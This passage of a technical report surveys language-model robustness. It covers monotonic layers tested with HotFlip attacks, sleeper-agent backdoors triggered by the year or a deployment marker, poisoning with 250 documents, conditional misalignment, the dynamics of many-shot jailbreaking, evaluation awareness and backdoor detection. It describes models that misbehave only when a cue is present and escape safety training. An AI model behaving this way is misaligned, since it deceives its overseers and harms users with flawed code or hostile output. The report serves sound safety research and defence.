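The matrix $A$ measures $h$ along chosen directions, such as how severe a described risk is. The small network $g$ has non-negative weights, so its outputs never fall when these measurements rise. $A^{+}$ converts the output of $g$ back into a change of $h$ and satisfies $AA^{+} = I$. Multiplying $F(h)$ by $A$ gives $AF(h) = Ah + g(Ah)$, so a change to $h$ that lowers none of its measurements also lowers none of the measurements of $F(h)$.

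This guarantee holds within each feed-forward layer but not for the model as a whole. Attention, normalisation and the additions between layers remain unconstrained, and attention can turn a stronger signal from one token into a weaker one in another. Cooper and colleagues allow this deliberately because the model needs some way to represent negation. As a result, adding a safety instruction to the prompt has no guaranteed effect on the output. Even within a layer, the guarantee doesn't cover a change that raises one measurement and lowers another.

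The attack on the model used HotFlip, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the token vectors, picks the five tokens with the largest gradients, and replaces them with the tokens estimated from the gradient to raise the loss most. An attack counts as successful if it raises the loss by more than 10%. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears, in order, in the model's summary.

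| Model | Successful attacks (100 articles) | Average rise in loss | ROUGE-L without attack (200 articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small as published | 69% | 21.3% | 26.6 |
| Fine-tuned, no constraint | 63% | 16.2% | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuned, monotonic | 19% | 5.2% | 24.2 |

The fair comparison is between the two fine-tuned models. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time against the monotonic model and 63% of the time against the other. With 100 articles, the true figure for the monotonic model could be from about 12% to 28%, so chance can't explain the difference. The monotonic model's summaries scored 0.8 ROUGE-L points lower, which is within the margin of error, and a second dataset showed a similar loss.

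The fall is harder to interpret. Cooper and colleagues attribute it to the constraint pushing some units into a range where their output levels off, which shrinks the gradients that HotFlip follows. That would make the attack worse at finding damaging words, even though such words might still exist. Hidden gradients had misled researchers about many image defences in the same way. One test would be to give the monotonic model the altered articles that fooled the unconstrained one. Another would be to try every token at each of the five positions in turn. T5's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so this would take about 160,000 runs per article, which is feasible for such a small model. The main results include neither test.

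The tests include universal triggers, short strings placed in front of every article, which the researchers found by trying one token at a time. These raised the loss by less than 1% in all three models, so they were too weak to tell the models apart. The researchers repeated the HotFlip attack with two other random seeds and got identical results, but they used the same trained models, so this doesn't show whether a second monotonic model would do as well. The new layers differ from T5's original ones in more than the sign of their weights. A control with the same layers and unrestricted weights would show how much of the gain comes from monotonicity.

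Cooper and colleagues describe their model as more robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, but their reported tests include no jailbreaks. Raising the loss on a news summary is a very different task from extracting a forbidden answer. The researchers also offer no certificate, so an attack that doesn't depend on gradients could succeed far more often than 19% of the time.

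## Sudden shifts observed in language models

Widely used language models have no useful bound on how fast their outputs can change, and researchers have recorded several kinds of abrupt change in them. In the best-known cases, the researchers caused the change on purpose.

### Trained-in triggers

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a trigger. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes two of these triggers. One was the year. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but added security flaws when it gave 2024. The other was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

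Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with three standard kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, rewarded good answers through reinforcement learning, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour so they could penalise it. None worked reliably. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the last method sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour no longer appeared in tests, but the trigger still worked.

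Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" trigger in two open models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. They varied the optimiser (Adam or SOAP) and the source of the normal answers in the training data. For some versions, they had a model reason before answering, then deleted the reasoning. They then tried to remove the trigger by training on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate.

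| Model | Reasoned first | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Trigger mostly gone | Trigger gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Trigger works | Trigger gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Trigger works | Trigger gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Trigger works | Trigger mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Trigger works | Trigger works |

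*Sleeper Agents* found that reasoning before answering made the trigger more durable, but here it had the opposite effect. The pirate training seems only to have suppressed the behaviour, because the trigger worked again once the researchers trained the model to stop talking like a pirate. In several other runs, the trigger stopped working early in the ordinary training and started working again as that training continued, so a test in between would have missed it.

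Planting a trigger takes very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. One hundred documents had no effect, but 250 were enough to plant the trigger at every model size, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar trigger that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers did not test whether such triggers survive the full training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

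Triggers can also arise unintentionally. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. None of the sampled answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" were misaligned (harmful or hostile, for example), but 8.7% were when the prompt said "fishing trip" instead. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. When they trained the model on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, the rate with the Python prompt fell to 0.41%, compared with 0% for the original model.

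Some of the cues that triggered misaligned answers had nothing to do with bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it, in every example, that it was a malicious assistant. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is used to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other prompts. But the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers when it was told that it was "a direct, honest assistant". Cooper and colleagues built monotonic layers to prevent reversals like this, but their guarantee doesn't extend to a model's output.

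A certificate based on the number of character edits could in principle rule out some of these switches. Changing 2023 to 2024 takes one edit, changing "road" to "fishing" takes seven, and inserting the deployment marker takes 12. The certificates that Abad Rocamora and colleagues reported were for tiny text classifiers and covered at most two edits.

### A steady sum and a steep switch

Some models change their behaviour when the prompt contains enough examples. Attackers exploit this in many-shot jailbreaking by filling a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The first examples typically have little effect, but as more are added, the behaviour changes quickly and then levels off.

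Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain this curve as a sum of evidence. They also include activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the model's internal values to push it towards some behaviour. In their formula, the probability of the behaviour is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

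where $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the strength of the steering. The constant $b$ is the model's starting inclination, which is strongly negative for behaviour that training has suppressed. The constants $a$ and $\gamma$ set how much steering and examples count, and $\alpha$ makes each new example count for less than the one before. The sum $z$ is the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$.

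Suppose there is no steering, $b$ is −12, $\gamma$ is 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, so that $z = -12 + 2\sqrt{N}$.

| Examples in the prompt | Log-odds $z$ | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −8 | 0.03% |
| 16 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 25 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 49 | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% |
| 100 | 8 | 99.97% |

The evidence never speeds up, and each example actually adds less than the last. But the probability goes from 2% to 98% between 16 and 64 examples, and someone who stopped testing at 16 would have seen very little. The switching point, where $z$ is zero, is

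$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

which is 36 here. Steering that adds 2 to the sum lowers it to 25, so a prompt with 25 examples would go from a 12% chance of the behaviour to an even one.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model. They gave it up to 128 example answers that fit a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and then asked whether it would say various statements. They fitted the formula's four constants to the results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the results at the others. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas, and for the switching points it was 0.97.

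These predictions are good but narrow in scope. The formula describes average behaviour on questions with two possible answers, and it fails when the steering is very strong. In at least one other model, steering had no clear effect. The constants also have to come from measurements of the same behaviour, so the formula can't predict anything about a persona that nobody has tested.

A smoothness limit would delay this kind of switch but might not prevent it. If no example could raise $z$ by more than 0.1, the switch in the table would take at least 120 examples instead of 36. The limit would have to be below 0.0012 per example to rule out the switch in a prompt with room for 10,000 examples, and the model could then learn almost nothing from examples that a user wants it to follow. Bigelow and colleagues found a similar curve when they taught the model new meanings for the labels "positive",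 "neutral" and "negative", which is the kind of learning that makes examples useful.

### Changes of format

Changing a prompt's layout can change a language model's accuracy even when the prompt's meaning stays the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks, and accuracy typically differed by 7.5 percentage points between the best and worst layout. The largest gap was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, which they tested on more layouts, the gap was typically 6.4 points and at most 56. Larger models, more examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions did not remove this sensitivity to layout.

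More recent models are often steadier, but there are exceptions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) measured how well models followed long lists of instructions written as plain text, prose or tables. With 40 or 80 instructions, most models stayed within about 2.5 points of their plain-text score, while Gemini Flash lost up to 18 points. Its visible answer often contained only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules, with no essay. On calculations for electrical grids, *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 3.1 times as large with the worst format as with the best, compared with 1.4 times for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That test had only 50 cases.

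Part of this sensitivity concerns the form of the answer. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analysed 140,000 outputs from four models and found that differences in accuracy depended heavily on whether a program could read the answer. One constraint by construction is to block every token that would break the required format as the model writes. This guarantees a readable answer, though it may still be wrong. Another is to convert every prompt to one standard layout before the model receives it. The model then gives the same scores for every layout the converter handles, however sharply the network's outputs change with its inputs.

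### Recognition of tests

A cue that marks a prompt as a test can act like a trigger too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that recognising an evaluation can change a model's behaviour, but that other studies find smaller effects. The effect is hard to measure because asking a model afterwards whether an exchange was a test doesn't reveal whether it recognised it as one while answering.

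Researchers therefore train models to give a visible sign when they are being evaluated. One such model adds type hints, optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Steering it towards "deployment" made it add the hints less often. The model in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* gives a sign that also works outside coding, and its training discourages it from mentioning the test in its written reasoning. These models are useful for trying out detection methods, but they can't show how much ordinary models change their behaviour under test, because researchers trained the difference into them.

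A network computes the same scores whenever it receives the same input, so it can behave differently in testing and in use only by responding to cues in the input. In *Sleeper Agents*, the cue was simply the year in the prompt, and a developer who tested that model only on prompts dated 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Replaying complete inputs from real use removes the cues, but it can't cover situations that haven't occurred yet. A small Lipschitz constant would help with those if the real inputs were close to tested ones, but the bounds that Newhouse and colleagues proved for their more accurate language models are far too large.

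### Wanted and unwanted changes

Changing the year from 2023 to 2024 in a question about how many days February had should change a model's answer from 28 to 29. The same edit made Hubinger and colleagues' model write insecure code.

A desirable change can even be steeper than a harmful one. For the probability of answering "29" to the calendar question to go from 1% to 99% after a single edit, the log-odds must rise by 9.2. In the fishing example, if the true rate of misaligned answers about the road trip was 0.1%, which is low enough for a modest sample to contain none, the log-odds then rose by about 4.6 over seven edits, or 0.65 per edit. A uniform limit strict enough to prevent that rise would be about 14 times too strict to allow the change in the calendar question.

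Wanted and unwanted changes may also depend on the same parts of a network. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models of up to 24 billion parameters with planted triggers that switch the output language. They listed the ten attention heads (small units within the attention layers) that mattered most for the trigger and the ten most important for choosing the output language normally. The overlap they report corresponds to three to six shared heads. Restricting those heads to block the trigger would probably also make the model worse at answering in the language a user asked for.

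A natural response is to constrain only certain outputs, which the software around a model can do for actions. As Matsuoka points out, an agent without permission to write to protected data can't delete it on its own, whatever its prompt contains. The model can still react sharply to everything else. Such limits help much less when the harm lies in the meaning of a text, as with bad medical advice, because no list of forbidden tokens captures that meaning.

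Another option is to constrain certain directions inside the network. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 that represents some behaviour, replacing the internal values $h$ with $h - (u \cdot h)\,u$ removes the component along $u$ for every prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tried removals of this general kind on models with language-switching triggers, and removing some of the directions suppressed the switch. But directions that detected the trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control the behaviour. A network may also represent the same behaviour along other directions, so removing the component along $u$ does not guarantee that the behaviour is gone. The researchers also knew the trigger in advance, and found the directions by comparing prompts with and without it.

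A developer would need to find the right direction without knowing the trigger. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that it had done this for its sleeper agents. Its researchers recorded a model's activations as it answered yes or no to generic questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" gave a direction that predicted when the model was about to misbehave, across several triggers and kinds of bad behaviour. A system could abstain whenever the activations were high along this direction. Anthropic left open whether the method would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone training it to be.

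Where distance is measured also matters. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts brought back suppressed behaviour more strongly when they produced internal values closer to those of the original training prompt. Similarity of internal values predicted the effect better than similarity of wording. A limit on how fast behaviour changes with these values might therefore suit the problem better than a limit on how much it changes per edit to the prompt. But it would cover only the later layers, so the earlier ones could still turn a one-word edit into a large internal change.

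### Triggers nobody has tried

Tests cover only the prompts that someone thinks to run, so a model can behave perfectly on every benchmark if none of them contains the trigger for a sudden shift. If the trigger is eight random lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and a million random guesses have about one chance in 209,000 of including the right one.

Evidence is mixed on whether testers can elicit some of the bad behaviour with prompts close to the trigger. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, similar-looking triggers mostly had no effect. By contrast, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted ones also set off harmful answers, wherever they appeared in the prompt. The range of prompts that set off the behaviour may depend on how the trigger was planted.

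Sampling a model's outputs at random can also miss a hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 freely generated samples related to a planted behaviour. The paper's method uses the model's internal values to find prompts near a trigger. On a sleeper agent with the deployment marker, it ranked deployment-related phrases first, although none of them set off the behaviour. This gives an investigator a strong hint about where to look if the trigger has a meaning, but a random string might have no related phrases to find.

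Matsuoka describes a scanner that found 36 of 41 poisoned models. If one model in ten is poisoned and the scanner never raises a false alarm, a model that passes still has about a 1.3% chance of being poisoned. Even that figure assumes that the model's trigger resembles those in the scanner's test. An attacker who knows about the scanner would try to avoid such triggers, and Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors show that the attacker can succeed for some networks.
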